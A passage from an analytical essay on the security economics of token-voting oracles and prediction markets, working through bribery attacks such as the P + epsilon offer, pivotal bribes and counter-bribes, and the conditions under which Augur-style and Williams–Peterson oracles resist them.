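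A betting platform holds other people's money, so when reporters steal open interest by betting on unlikely outcomes, as Williams and Peterson describe, the other bettors bear the loss. Let L be the platform's own loss from a false answer, mainly the future business of customers who leave. Before counting the reporters' losses on their tokens, the coalition gets I − L by lying and b by telling the truth. If I is $6 million, L is $1 million and b is $100,000, lying brings in $5 million and telling the truth brings in $100,000. The reporters' token losses would have to exceed $4.9 million to deter the coalition.

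Those losses may also be smaller when the querier is part of the coalition. In Williams and Peterson's design, whoever asks the next question decides which tokens still earn fees, so a platform that took part in the lie can keep paying the liars. Other platforms that use the oracle could refuse to pay them, but an oracle with a single customer doesn't have that protection.

Some queriers would benefit directly from a false answer. An insurer that owes $6 million if a hurricane reached the coast saves that amount, at its policyholders' expense, if the oracle wrongly reports that it didn't. The insurer has the strongest motive to bribe token holders.

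Comparing attack cost with total gain doesn't depend on the cancellation. It still works when the victims are bettors or policyholders, provided that the analyst counts their losses in I and the liars actually lose value on their tokens.

### Open interest on live markets

News reports often give trading volume, which can't stand in for I because a share that changes hands ten times adds to volume ten times but to open interest only once. The $2.7 billion reported in *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026), for example, is the face value of contracts traded on the US midterm elections through 4 November. Likewise, we can't tell from the $7 million traded in Polymarket's disputed mineral-deal market how much a false Yes transferred.

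DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume* put open interest on 31 May 2026 at $595.2 million for Kalshi, $499.8 million for Polymarket and $49.0 million for Polymarket US. Kalshi decides its own outcomes, so its total isn't native open interest for any token-holder oracle. Some of Polymarket's contracts settle on price feeds, so a corrupt token vote could have redirected at most $499.8 million on its main platform that day, not counting parasitic bets.

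These sums can change quickly around events. The Block's *Kalshi, Polymarket open interest falls 20% as World Cup frenzy winds down* (2026) reports that the two platforms' combined open interest rose from $1.2 billion in late May to a peak of about $2 billion in early July. A few days before the World Cup final, it had fallen by a fifth. EconoTimes' *Polymarket U.S. Market Open Interest Stands Near $360 Million* (2026) reports that open interest in that market was about $360 million on 27 November, about 53 per cent higher than a week earlier.

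Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B*, attributes part of the growth in April 2026 to sports, geopolitical and election bets that stay open for weeks or months. A coalition that could decide every unsettled question would count these bets toward its possible gain, even if their events were still far off.

Augur adjusts its fees every seven days to keep the total value of its tokens high enough relative to native open interest. The later edition of *Augur* calculates that a token value of three times native open interest is sufficient under its assumptions, but sets a target of five times, so open interest could suddenly rise by about 67 per cent before the tokens were worth too little. It also suggests that speculators may buy tokens when they see open interest rising, which would help close any shortfall before the next fee change. A one-week rise of 53 per cent,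 like Polymarket US's in November, would use up most of the margin. In the hypothetical oracle, the same rise would take native open interest from $4 million to $6.1 million. With parasitic bets still at half the native amount, the gross gain would rise from $6 million to about $9.2 million.

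## The cost of buying a majority where voters are paid to agree

A coalition needs more than half of the votes to get a false answer. If the oracle pays voters for agreeing with each other, a briber can sometimes get that majority for almost nothing, far less than half of what the voters would have earned by being honest or half of what their tokens are worth.

Suppose 1,001 people with one vote each report True or False on a question, and the truth is True. The oracle pays P = $10 to everyone who votes with the majority and nothing to anyone else. A voter's payoff then depends on which answer wins:

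| Winning answer | Vote True | Vote False |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 |
| False | $0 | $10 |

If the truth is a Schelling point, everyone expects True to win and votes for it.

### An offer that costs nothing if it works

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes an attack on this game that Andrew Miller thought of. The attacker promises P plus a small amount, ε, to everyone who votes False, but only if True wins. If ε is 10 cents, the payoffs become:

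| Winning answer | Vote True | Vote False |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $10.10 |
| False | $0 | $10 |

Voting False now pays more whichever answer wins. If everyone votes False, each voter collects $10 from the oracle and the attacker owes nothing.

Voters who are certain that True will win still do better by voting False, because they expect to collect the extra 10 cents. The attacker therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone that the attack will succeed. As Buterin points out, the attacker carries the whole risk of failure.

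Voters have to believe the promise, so the attacker deposits the money in a smart contract. The contract pays only if True wins, which takes at least 501 votes, so at most 500 people can have voted False and claim the money. The deposit is therefore 500 × $10.10 = $5,050, about half of what the oracle would pay 1,001 honest voters. If False wins, the attacker gets the full deposit back. Locking it up for a two-day vote costs about $2.20 in lost interest at 8 per cent a year.

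*Cryptoeconomic Concepts from Vitalik*, a set of notes on Buterin's ideas, distinguishes an attacker's budget from the cost of the attack. Here the budget is a little over P per claim, but a successful attacker never spends it, so the cost is zero. Comparing the gross gain with the $5,050 budget therefore overstates the cost of a successful attack.

### The tied vote

The two-row table leaves out one case. In the discussion under DanielVarga's post about the attack, a commenter pointed out that a bare honest majority can also be an equilibrium. The reason is that a false answer usually harms the voters too. Suppose it takes $8 off the value of each voter's tokens. The payoffs then depend on the other 1,000 votes:

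| The other 1,000 votes | Vote True | Vote False |
|---|---|---|
| At least 501 True | $10 | $10.10 |
| 500 True, 500 False | $10 | $2 |
| At least 501 False | −$8 | $2 |

Voting False is better unless the other votes are tied, in which case the last voter decides the result. If 501 people vote True and 500 vote False, each of the 501 casts a deciding vote and would lose $8 by switching. Nobody wants to change their vote, so the true answer wins by one vote.

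Buterin replied that he doesn't consider such an equilibrium realistic, because confusion and mistakes would disrupt it in any large group. The low chance of an exact tie supports his view. It would be only about 2.5 per cent even if each of the other 1,000 voters tossed a fair coin.

The attacker can also remove the exception by promising an extra $8.10 to anyone whose False vote is pivotal. Voting False then beats voting True by at least 10 cents in every row. The extra is owed only if there are exactly 501 False votes, and would then total 501 × $8.10, or about $4,060. The contract never has to pay both the extra and the original bribe, since the extra is owed only if False wins and the bribe only if True wins. The $5,050 deposit covers either.

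### Paying only for a pivotal vote

Promising to compensate only pivotal voters works even when the oracle doesn't reward agreement. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee's decisions at no cost, and that a key condition is being able to reward pivotal votes differently from others.

In a simple example, five token holders vote by simple majority. Each would lose $8 if the false answer won, and none earns anything for voting. A briber promises each holder 1 cent for a False vote, plus $8 if that vote is pivotal.

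| False votes among the other four | Vote True | Vote False |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $0.01 |
| 2 | $0 | −$8 + $8 + $0.01 = $0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | −$8 | −$7.99 |

Each holder is always 1 cent better off voting False, so all five do. No holder is then pivotal, because any one of them could switch without changing the result. The briber pays 5 cents, and the holders lose a total of $40. The briber still has to be able to show that it has $24.03, because if exactly three holders voted False, all three would be pivotal and it would owe each of them $8.01.

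A single person who owned all the tokens would want $40 to accept the false answer, so spreading the votes over five people makes the decision far cheaper to buy. The attack would go ahead even if the briber gained only $1. Agreeing to vote True doesn't help the holders. They would all be much better off if everyone kept the agreement, but each could gain a cent by breaking it.

The attack costs only 5 cents relative to what a holder would get by refusing, although it does $40 of damage. A holder who refuses while the other four vote False still loses the $8.

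Dal Bó's 2004 working paper of the same title, Dal Bó (2004), goes through the assumptions one at a time. The briber can see every vote and pay accordingly. The voters care about the result but not about how they themselves voted. They can talk, but they can't bind each other by contract. The decision needs less than unanimity. Here is what the five-holder example costs the briber, to the nearest dollar, when one of these assumptions fails:

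| Change to the example | Least the briber must pay |
|---|---|
| None | almost nothing |
| A false answer requires all five votes | $40 |
| The bribe can't depend on whether a vote is pivotal | $24 |
| Each False vote also costs its caster $3, whichever answer wins | $12 |
| The holders first sign a contract that fines anyone who votes False | whatever they choose |

Requiring unanimity would make every holder pivotal, but it would also let any one of them block every answer. The $24 figure is $8 for each of three holders, who must now receive full compensation. In the $12 case, the briber pays four holders $3 each and promises each of them $8 more if they are pivotal. None of them ever is, so the briber never pays the $8. Buying three votes would cost $33, because all three holders would be pivotal.

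Smart contracts make the last row more practical for token holders than for most committees. But thousands of holders would have to lock up money and agree on the correct answer before the vote, and each would prefer to let others do this.

Hiding how much each voter stands to lose doesn't necessarily protect them. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* studies a buyer who expects the bribed members to collude on the outcome they like best. Suppose there are three members, and each one's loss is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If everyone with a loss below v accepts the bribe, a member whose loss is v is pivotal with probability 2v(1 − v), and so expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by accepting, which is at most 8/27 of a dollar, or about 30 cents. Offering each member slightly more than that, about 89 cents in total, leaves no equilibrium in which they vote the proposal down. Paying only two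 members would take up to $1 each, since each would be much more likely to be pivotal.

### Counter-bribes

The people on the other side of the attacker's bets lose what the attacker gains, so they have a reason to make an offer of their own. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, works through what happens when they do. Suppose an honest bettor promises $12 to everyone who votes True if False wins. The payoffs are now:

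| Winning answer | Vote True | Vote False |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $10.10 |
| False | $12 | $10 |

Neither vote is always better, because voters want to be on the losing side, which collects the bribes. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the losing briber pays, and owes money to up to half the voters.

The post tentatively suggests that each voter would choose the side with the larger bribe with probability H/(L + H), where H is the larger bribe and L the smaller. That gives 54 per cent for True. This can't be an equilibrium with 1,001 voters, because if everyone voted that way independently, True would win more than 99 per cent of the time, and each voter would then prefer False for the extra 10 cents. Voters are indifferent when True wins about 95 per cent of the time, which happens if each votes True with about 53 per cent probability.

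The post's main conclusion still holds. Because the vote is close, the losing side pays nearly the maximum. In this example the attacker would usually lose and owe nearly $4,800, so an attacker who fears a richer opponent has good reason not to start.

This defence works only if somebody notices the attack in time and has the money and the motive to respond. If thousands of bettors would each lose $50, each would prefer that somebody else pay for the counter-bribe. Buterin makes a similar point about an attacker who steals from many people, so that no single victim has much reason to fight back. The attacker can also make the offers privately, since a voter who does better by voting False however the others vote doesn't need to know what they have heard. A defender who responds by raising the bid takes on the same risk as the attacker.

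A reply to the forum post cites a real example, the takeover battle in Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum, where one side made shareholders an offer like these and the other responded with its own.

### Splitting votes to drain the briber

Voters could also try to take the attacker's money and still have the oracle report the truth. If 501 of them vote True and 500 vote False, True wins, the oracle pays $5,010 and the attacker pays $5,050. The voters together get $50 more than if everyone had been honest.

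They could organise this by each putting 51 per cent of their tokens on True and 49 per cent on False, as Buterin mentioned in the discussion of DanielVarga's post. Each voter would earn about $10.05. But a voter who moved all their tokens to False would earn $10.10, and it would take only twenty of the 1,001 voters doing this for False to win. Buterin's general explanation is that a voter's expected payoff changes linearly with the share they put on False, so if putting a little more there is better, putting everything there is better still.

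This defence is stronger if the oracle divides a fixed $10,010 among the winning voters instead of paying each of them $10. Every person who switches to False then raises the reward for those who stay with True. If the attacker offers $10.10 for a False vote, there is an equilibrium in which 991 people vote True and get slightly over $10.10 each, while ten vote False. The attacker pays those ten a total of $101 and fails to change the result.

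To make False the better vote in every case, the attacker would have to offer more than the most a True voter could earn, which is $10,010 ÷ 501, or $19.98. Offering $20 requires a deposit of $10,000. The fixed pool doubles the capital the attacker needs, but a successful attack still costs the attacker nothing.

### Appeals

An attacker needs more money to win several votes than to win one. Kleros, which settles disputes with juries of randomly chosen token holders, allows appeals, so an attacker may have to win over more than one jury. Jurors who disagree with the final ruling lose part of their stake to those who agree with it (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros*), so a juror in the first round must predict what later juries will decide. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* describes the number of jurors and the fees as growing exponentially with each appeal, which it presents as a defence against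 bribery.

Suppose the juries have 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 members. If there is only one round and True wins it, at most one juror can have voted False. If True wins only in the fifth round, the attacker may owe money to all 56 earlier jurors and 31 of the last 63. The attacker's deposit must therefore cover 87 claims instead of one, and each claim must include the juror's lost stake.

Lesaege and colleagues argue that appeals also make it harder for jurors to coordinate, because nobody yet knows who will sit on a future jury. But this doesn't stop the P + ε offer, because a contract can promise to pay whoever is chosen.

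William George and Clément Lesaege have analysed the attack on several systems of this kind. A co-author's summary under the post on bidding wars describes another defence, which combines appeals with a fixed reward shared among the winners. Some voters then find it worthwhile to force an appeal, hoping that the attacker will run out of money and lose the next round, and that they will collect the bribe. This defence does not need a rich opponent, but it depends on voters doubting that the attacker can pay for every round. They have no reason to doubt this if the contract already holds enough money to pay the largest possible jury. Somebody must also pay the rising appeal fees.

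Buterin considered a more extreme version with an endless series of votes, each deciding who deserved a reward in the previous one. An attacker could corrupt one distant round, rather than every future round, by paying everyone, whoever wins. People in the round before it would then have a reason to lie, and so on back to the present. The deposit is also finite, because people value distant rewards less. If each round pays $10 and voters discount the future by 1 per cent per round, the whole series is worth about $1,000 to each of them.

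### Secret ballots

Dal Bó's pivotal bribes require the briber to know who voted for what, so permanent secrecy raises the cost in the five-holder example from a few cents to $24. Public voting can still be the better choice if voters would lose a great deal by openly voting the wrong way, as a legislator might lose their seat. Their votes can then be just as expensive to buy, and the public can see whom to remove.

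Votes are hard to keep secret when voters are paid to agree. The oracle has to determine who voted with the majority before it can pay them, and a visible payment reveals how they voted.

Even during a temporary secret phase like UMA's, a voter can usually prove to a briber how they voted. Typically each voter first publishes a scrambled version of the vote, made with a secret number, and later reveals the number so that everyone can check the vote. A voter can give the briber that number early. Effective secrecy would have to prevent voters from proving their own votes while still letting the oracle pay them correctly.

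### Penalties for the minority

An oracle can make losing a vote expensive instead of hiding votes. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a rule under which minority voters forfeit part of a large deposit. They lose a larger share when the vote is closer, and all of it when the vote is nearly tied.

Suppose each of the 1,001 voters has deposited $1,000, and the oracle destroys whatever the minority forfeits. Someone who votes False and narrowly loses is then out $1,010, including the missed reward. The attacker has to promise slightly more than that, so the contract needs about $505,000 to cover 500 claims, or half of all deposits. If the oracle instead gives the forfeited money to the majority, the contract needs roughly twice as much, because a True voter could also gain almost $1,000.

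This is at least a hundred times the original deposit, which excludes most attackers. But a successful attack still costs only the interest, about $220 over two days. The penalty also deters honest people from voting True once they expect the attack to succeed, because they would lose their deposit.

The oracle can't penalise liars because it has no independent way to identify them. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, gives the example of an oracle whose voters report that San Francisco's temperature is four billion degrees. Even then, the oracle's data would be the same if the voters were honest and the temperature really were that high.

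Some blockchains can identify offenders. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) analyses how much this helps in blockchains whose operators, called validators, stake tokens and vote on which transactions to accept. A validator who signs two contradictory versions of the record leaves proof of the offence. The system can then confiscate the validator's deposit (slashing) or exclude them from newly issued tokens (dilution).

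A guided bribe pays a validator for misbehaving whether or not the attack succeeds, while an effective bribe pays only if it succeeds. The P + ε offer is neither, since it pays only if the attack fails. Without slashing, honest behaviour remains an equilibrium under an effective bribe, because no validator can collect the bribe by misbehaving alone. A guided bribe removes that equilibrium, because when everyone else is honest, a small validator can take the money without affecting the price of their tokens.

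Slashing restores the honest equilibrium if each validator's deposit is worth more than the bribe. For example, a validator who has deposited 1,000 tokens at $10 each would want more than $10,000 to misbehave alone. But everyone taking a bribe can also remain an equilibrium. If the validator expects all the others to take part, and a successful attack would cut the price to $2, staying honest saves a deposit worth only $2,000, so any bribe above that is enough. The more an attack lowers the token's price, the less the attacker has to pay each validator to take part. If the price would fall to zero, the deposit does not deter anyone who expects the attack to succeed.

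Karakostas and colleagues also calculate how large a bribing budget slashing could withstand on real blockchains. Ethereum had $64.6 billion in deposits on 26 January 2024, and the limit was a third of that, $21.5 billion, because such an attack works only if at least a third of the validators sign contradictory records. This protection depends on proof of misbehaviour that anyone can check. A false vote about an election provides no such proof, so an ordinary voting oracle doesn't have the same protection. The finding that a lower token price makes lying cheaper to sustain doesn't depend on proof, and it applies to any oracle that holds deposits in its own token.

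### Bribery contracts that already work

In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built and tested three smart contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators. Each contract holds the briber's money, checks proof that a validator did what the briber wanted, and releases the payment.

The contract closest to an oracle bribe buys votes for a particular block, which is a batch of transactions. A briber due to propose the next two blocks can use it to remove a block that an honest validator has just added. The contract can check the signatures on thousands of validators' votes at once. At July 2025 prices, the transaction fees were $4.87 to set up the contract, $2.18 to make an offer and $1.52 to claim a bribe.

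Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculated that the bribes would total less than 0.09 ether, about $334, in every case where the attack works. Ethereum's validators had about $115 billion at stake. The bribes are small because the attack doesn't require anything that Ethereum punishes by slashing, so validators give up only their reward for one vote. But by the paper's formula, a briber with 10 per cent of the stake would need nearly half of the other validators, by stake, to accept.

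Another contract pays validators to leave the system, which increases the briber's share of those who remain. This costs much more, 9.23 ether per validator, because anyone who leaves gives up years of income. Raising the largest staking group's share from 23.9 to 33 per cent would take about 318,000 departures and 2.9 million ether in bribes. The same network, with the same total stake, is thus very cheap or very expensive to attack depending on what each validator has to give up.

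The third contract lets validators sell their influence over the random numbers that Ethereum uses to choose block proposers. Oracles that choose jurors at random would face a similar danger if someone could influence the source of randomness.

These were working programs, but the bribe totals come from a model of how validators would respond, not from an attack on the live network. The programs tested the parts that oracles share. Token holders also sign their votes, and a contract can check signatures whatever the vote is about. A P + ε contract would also need the winning answer, which is easy to get because the oracle publishes it on the blockchain for other contracts to use.

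Oracle voters differ from validators in ways that can make bribery harder. They may lose tokens if they vote with the minority, while the validators in these attacks risk no slashing. They also have days rather than seconds to hear about an attack and organise against it. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest rewarding people who expose bribery, which might work better with that extra time. They also expect that bribe-takers could use cryptographic proofs to hide their identities, which would make them harder to expose and give them less to fear from a public record.

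### Why the value of the stake sets no minimum

Suppose the hypothetical oracle, with 10 million tokens at $10 each, pays voters 1 cent per token for agreeing with the majority. Buying half the tokens would take more than $50 million. An attacker could instead offer 1.1 cents for each token that votes False, payable only if False loses, which requires a deposit of about $55,000. When False wins, the attacker collects the $6 million gain and gets the deposit back.

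Under Sztorc's penalty, the minority in a close vote loses all its tokens. This raises the deposit to about $50 million, but the attacker still gets it back if the attack succeeds. Two days' interest on the deposit is about $22,000, far less than a gain of $6 million.

A possible fall in the token's price doesn't change this. If a false answer would halve the price, holders would lose $50 million in total. But as Newman found for miners, such a loss raises the bribe a holder would need only to the extent that their own vote affects the result, and the attacker can promise to compensate anyone whose vote decides it.

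Larger stakes do increase the risk to the attacker. If some holders refuse to lie at any price, the attack may narrowly fail and leave the attacker owing the full $50 million. With $6 million to gain, the attacker expects to lose money if the chance of such a failure is above about 11 per cent. Buterin suggested that enough altruism might explain why Bitcoin has survived although its miners face a similar game. That protection depends on how many people are honest and how well the attacker can judge their number, and an analyst cannot infer either from the token's price.

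A successful attack is guaranteed to cost the attacker money only if each false vote costs its caster money, whichever answer wins. The loss must therefore depend on the truth rather than on the majority. In Dal Bó's terms, this loss is the $3 that each false vote cost its caster in the five-holder example. The attacker must then cover it for slightly more than half of the tokens. In the hypothetical oracle, the total would exceed the $6 million gain only if the loss were more than about $1.20 per token.

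## The cost of buying a majority where liars lose their tokens' value

A false vote costs its caster money whichever answer wins if somebody other than the voters later decides who lied. Williams and Peterson give this job to the queriers. Their simplest oracle pays no reward for agreeing with the majority and has no disputes. Each question goes through five steps:

1. A querier submits a question with its list of possible outcomes and pays a fee.
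2. The oracle divides the fee equally among all the tokens in the reporting pool, before anyone reports.
3. Each holder reports an outcome or abstains. All of a holder's tokens count for the outcome they report.
4. The oracle returns the outcome with the most tokens, choosing at random if there is a tie.
5. The next querier drops every token whose owner reported a false outcome or abstained, and pays the next fee only to the rest.

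Suppose the owners of 6 million of the hypothetical oracle's 10 million tokens report False, and the owners of the other 4 million report True. The oracle returns False, the contracts pay the wrong bettors, and nothing reverses those payments. But the next fee goes only to the owners who reported True, and the other 6 million tokens never earn a fee again.

The liars keep their share of the fee for the question they lied about, because the oracle pays it in advance. Their loss is the fall in their tokens' price.

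### The economic soundness condition

Let p be the price of a token still in the pool and p′ the price of one that queriers have dropped. The minimum cost of a false answer follows from the voting rule:

1. True wins if more than half of the tokens report it.
2. A false answer therefore requires the owners of at least half of the tokens, T/2, to lie or abstain.
3. Each of those tokens loses p − p′ in value.
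4. Their owners together lose at least ½(p − p′)T.

The attack can't pay if this loss is larger than the gross gain:

I < ½(p − p′)T

Williams and Peterson call this the economic soundness condition. If dropped tokens are worthless, the cost of a false answer in the hypothetical oracle is ½ × $10 × 10 million = $50 million, more than eight times the $6 million gain. If a dropped token keeps 30 per cent of its price, perhaps because buyers expect some queriers to keep paying its owner, the cost is ½ × $7 × 10 million = $35 million.

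The prices in the condition are those of the next round, after the lie. They can differ from today's price because fewer tokens share the fees, which raises the price of each truthful token, and because customers may leave, which lowers it. Suppose the holders of just over half of the tokens lie and a fraction f of the oracle's future fees survives. The remaining tokens, slightly under 5 million, then share fees worth $100 million × f, so each is worth about $20f. Using today's price of $10 therefore means assuming that f is about one half.

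If only a tenth of the tokens' total value survives, a truthful token is worth $2, and a briber who buys reports from many small holders pays them about $10 million instead of $50 million. These holders expect the collapse whatever they do, so they want compensation only for the $2 per token they give up by lying. Someone who already owns half of the tokens loses the full $50 million by lying, because they could have prevented the collapse by telling the truth.

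### Why pivotal bribes fail

The attacks on majority voting worked because a voter who joined the winning side lost nothing by lying. Here a holder's loss depends on their own report. The table shows what one token is worth after the vote, first without a bribe and then with a bribe of $10.10 for reporting False, paid only if True wins.

| Winning answer | Report True | Report False | Report False, with the offer |
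|---|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 | $10.10 |
| False | $10 | $0 | $0 |

A holder who expects False to win still does better by reporting True. The attacker must therefore promise more than $10 in that case too, and has to pay it when the attack succeeds. Buying the votes of half the tokens costs slightly over $50 million.

Promising extra money to pivotal voters doesn't help the briber either, because the other voters will no longer lie for a tiny bribe. A holder with 100 tokens loses $1,000 by lying, whether or not their vote changes the result.

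### Who drops the liars

This protection depends on queriers dropping the right tokens, but Williams and Peterson acknowledge that queriers have no direct reason to do so. Within a single round, the querier has already paid the fee and received the answer by the time it updates the pool, so it gets the same payoff whichever tokens it drops.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium treats all the reporters as one player, who chooses the answer and can produce it at the lowest possible cost. A querier can follow any of four rules, and the reporters' best reply depends on which one they expect. This table gives their payoffs in the hypothetical oracle, leaving out the fee, which they receive in every case:

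| Which tokens the querier drops | Payoff from a true answer | Payoff from a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that lied | $0 | −$44 million |
| Those that told the truth | −$50 million | $6 million |
| Those on the losing side | $0 | $6 million |
| Those on the winning side | −$50 million | −$44 million |

Reporters do better by lying under every rule except the one that drops liars. The querier is indifferent between the rules, so each rule and the reporters' best reply to it form an equilibrium.

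Williams and Peterson therefore appeal to the repeated game. A querier who pays liars can expect more lies, and would then do better not to use the oracle. They also show that honest play in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which means that honest play can last, but not that people will settle on it. They leave open whether any mechanism could make queriers strictly prefer to drop liars when the contract can't check the facts.

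As long as an oracle's majority tells the truth, dropping liars and dropping the losing side remove the same tokens. Ten years of true answers therefore wouldn't show which rule queriers would follow after a successful lie.

The threat also works only if the oracle has future business. If its only customer announces that the next question will be the last, no token will earn fees afterwards. The tokens of truthful and lying holders are then both worth nothing, so the cost of a false answer disappears.

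### A small holder with a large bet

Williams and Peterson also prove that reporting the truth is each holder's best choice whatever the others do, as long as queriers always drop liars. The proof assumes that liars share the gross gain in proportion to their tokens. If the holders of half the supply lied, one with 100,000 tokens, or 1 per cent of the supply, would get 2 per cent of the gain. That holder would gain $120,000 and lose $1 million on the tokens.

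But bets don't have to follow token holdings. Suppose this holder owns every losing bet and would collect the whole $6 million. If the other votes are so evenly split that the holder's 1 per cent decides the result, lying costs them $1 million and brings in $6 million. Honesty is therefore no longer their best choice in every case.

Two weaker conclusions still hold. Honest reporting remains a Nash equilibrium, because if everyone else reports the truth, this holder can't change the result and only loses $1 million by lying. There is also no equilibrium in which everybody votes and False wins. The liars would own at least half of the tokens, so together they would lose at least $50 million and gain at most $6 million. At least one of them would therefore lose more than they gained from the false answer, and would do better by reporting True. This argument holds however the bets are divided,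 and so does the comparison for coalitions whose members can pay one another.

Both conclusions depend on the other holders paying attention. The condition counts abstainers' losses as part of the cost of a false answer, but an attacker doesn't have to compensate someone who forgot to vote. The bettor with $6 million to gain could afford to lose up to 600,000 tokens, or 6 per cent of the supply, so they would profit from lying if the holders of fewer tokens than that reported the truth.

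### If queriers follow the larger branch

In a fork, queriers choose which branch of the token to use. If they choose the branch that most tokens went to, they abandon the losing side, and the game again rewards holders for agreeing with the majority. A holder who expects False to win should then report False, and the bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds becomes effective.

*Branching Oracle-enshrined Rollup Governance* describes a fork for a rollup, a secondary ledger whose money sits in contracts on a main blockchain. Token holders move to one of two versions of the ledger, and the version with more tokens becomes the "recommended" one. While they are choosing, the contracts should release money only if both versions give the same instruction. This protects undisputed withdrawals, but afterwards users have a reason to join the version the contracts recognise.

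Augur's rules also favour the larger branch, since unsettled markets can move only to that branch. The later edition of *Augur* still predicts that the larger branch's tokens will become worthless if its answer is false, because new markets would open on the branch with the true answer.

The assumption matters even if holders are merely unsure what queriers will do. Suppose they think there is a probability r that queriers will follow the larger branch, and that the favoured token will be worth $10. If False wins, a False token is worth $10r on average and a True token $10(1 − r). The difference is $10(1 − 2r), so the cost of buying half of the tokens is

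½ × $10(1 − 2r) × 10 million = $50 million × (1 − 2r)

This falls to $6 million at r = 44 per cent, where the attack breaks even, and to zero at 50 per cent. The attacker still needs a deposit of about $50 million to compensate liars if True wins, but gets it back if False wins.

*Cryptoeconomic oracles*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, points out that unless a contract forces users to choose a branch, they may not bother, or may not know that a fork is happening. But forks that follow contract rules are likely to happen more often, including over honest differences of interpretation. Each fork divides the community into smaller branches, which are cheaper to attack.

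### Augur's Market Cap Security Theorem

*Augur* deals with inattentive holders by counting only the tokens that move to the true branch during a fork. Let S be that share of the supply. An attacker has to move more than ST tokens to a false branch to beat them, and each of these tokens loses p − p′. The fork gives the right answer if

I < (p − p′)ST

It also gives the right answer whenever S is more than half, because too few tokens are left for any false branch to win. If S is half or less, solving the inequality for the value of all the tokens, pT, gives

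pT > I × p / ((p − p′)S)

This is the Market Cap Security Theorem. If S is one-half, it matches the economic soundness condition.

*Augur* assumes that tokens on a false branch are worthless. With p′ = 0 and parasitic bets again at half the native amount, I is 1.5Iₐ, so the tokens must be worth 1.5/S times native open interest. The last column gives this value for the example's $4 million of native bets.

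| Share of tokens moving to the true branch | Required multiple of native open interest | Required token value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | $12 million |
| 30% | 5 | $20 million |
| 20% | 7.5 | $30 million |
| 5% | 30 | $120 million |

The 2018 edition of *Augur* assumed that 20 per cent of tokens would move to the true branch, so it required a multiple of 7.5. An appendix gives multiples of about 2, 10.5 and 63 under other assumptions. The 2020 edition assumed 50 per cent, which gives a minimum multiple of 3, and it based its target of 5 on that minimum.

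The change makes the same tokens appear able to protect two and a half times as much money. The 2020 edition supports it with an argument about incentives rather than observations of a fork. The argument is that nearly all holders will move their tokens, since those who stay behind lose them, and that about half of the tokens will go to the true branch, since attackers have no reason to move more than half themselves.

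This reasoning fits holders who follow the news, but not those who have lost their passwords, died or forgotten about a small balance. *Augur* concedes that nobody can know the share in advance, and that holders who pick a false branch by mistake have the same effect as attackers. The hypothetical oracle, with tokens worth $100 million, has a comfortable margin if the share is 20 per cent but fails if it is 5 per cent.

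### Can fees support the price?

Whether either condition holds depends on the token's price, which speculation can push to any level. Williams and Peterson ask whether fees alone could support a high enough price.

1. A betting platform charges a fee rate x on its bets. If I is the money at stake on each question, each question brings in xI.
2. With n questions a year, reporters receive nxI a year.
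3. Investors want a yearly yield Y from holding tokens, so they bid the price to the point where pT = nxI/Y.
4. If dropped tokens are worthless, the economic soundness condition is I < ½pT, which becomes I < nxI/(2Y).
5. Dividing both sides by I and rearranging gives x > 2Y/n.

The required fee does not depend on the size of the bets, because fees rise in proportion to them. Williams and Peterson work out two cases. If investors want a return of 30 per cent a year and the platform asks one question a month, the fee must exceed 2 × 0.3/12 = 5 per cent, which many bettors would refuse to pay. If investors want 25 per cent a year and the platform asks one question a week, the fee must exceed 2 × 0.25/52, or about 0.96 per cent, so 1 per cent is just enough.

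A price that looks safe may have little support from fees. Suppose the hypothetical oracle settles $4 million of bets every week for a 1 per cent fee. Its fees come to $2.08 million a year, which at a 25 per cent yield supports a total token value of $8.3 million, or 83 cents per token. Buyers who pay $10 must be counting on growth or on reselling at a higher price. At 83 cents, a false answer would cost about $4.2 million, which is more than the $4 million of native bets but less than the $6 million gain when parasitic bets are included. Parasitic bets bring in no fees, so allowing for them raises the minimum fee from 0.96 to 1.44 per cent.

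The test also assumes that an attacker can steal the bets on only one question at a time. Suppose each weekly question stays open for 13 weeks, so that 13 are always unsettled, and that winning a fork gives the attacker control of them all. The gain is then 13 times larger while yearly fees stay the same, and the minimum fee rises from 0.96 to 12.5 per cent, even without parasites. In this case n should be four, the number of times the platform's open interest turns over each year, rather than the number of questions.

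Each week, Augur multiplies its fee, initially 1 per cent, by the ratio of the tokens' target value to their current value. If the tokens are worth $15 million and the target is $20 million, the fee rises from 1 to 1.33 per cent. It can't go above 33.3 per cent or below 0.01 per cent. With a target of five times open interest and a 25 per cent yield, the fee would have to be 5 × 0.25/n, where n is the number of times open interest turns over in a year. Fees alone couldn't support the target if the average bet lasted longer than about 97 days, because open interest would turn over fewer than about 3.75 times a year and the required fee would exceed the ceiling.

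The contract also needs the token's price, which *Augur* takes from trusted third-party price feeds. Anyone who inflated the price in those feeds would lower the fee and make the oracle appear safe when it wasn't.

This protection costs money every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Deterring a gain of $6 million takes tokens worth at least $12 million, and investors who want 25 per cent on them must receive $3 million in fees every year. The economist Eric Budish similarly argued that an attacker of Bitcoin gains once, but the payments to miners that deter the attack must continue and must grow with the amount at risk. He also found that an attack costs much more if it destroys the value of specialised equipment that miners can't use for anything else. In an oracle, tokens that become worthless have the same effect. At a 25 per cent yield, a false answer costs the liars two years of the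 whole oracle's fees, while missing the fee for one question would cost them almost nothing.

### Borrowed tokens and short sales

The conditions add up the losses on lying tokens, whoever owns them. They deter a coalition only if its members bear those losses.

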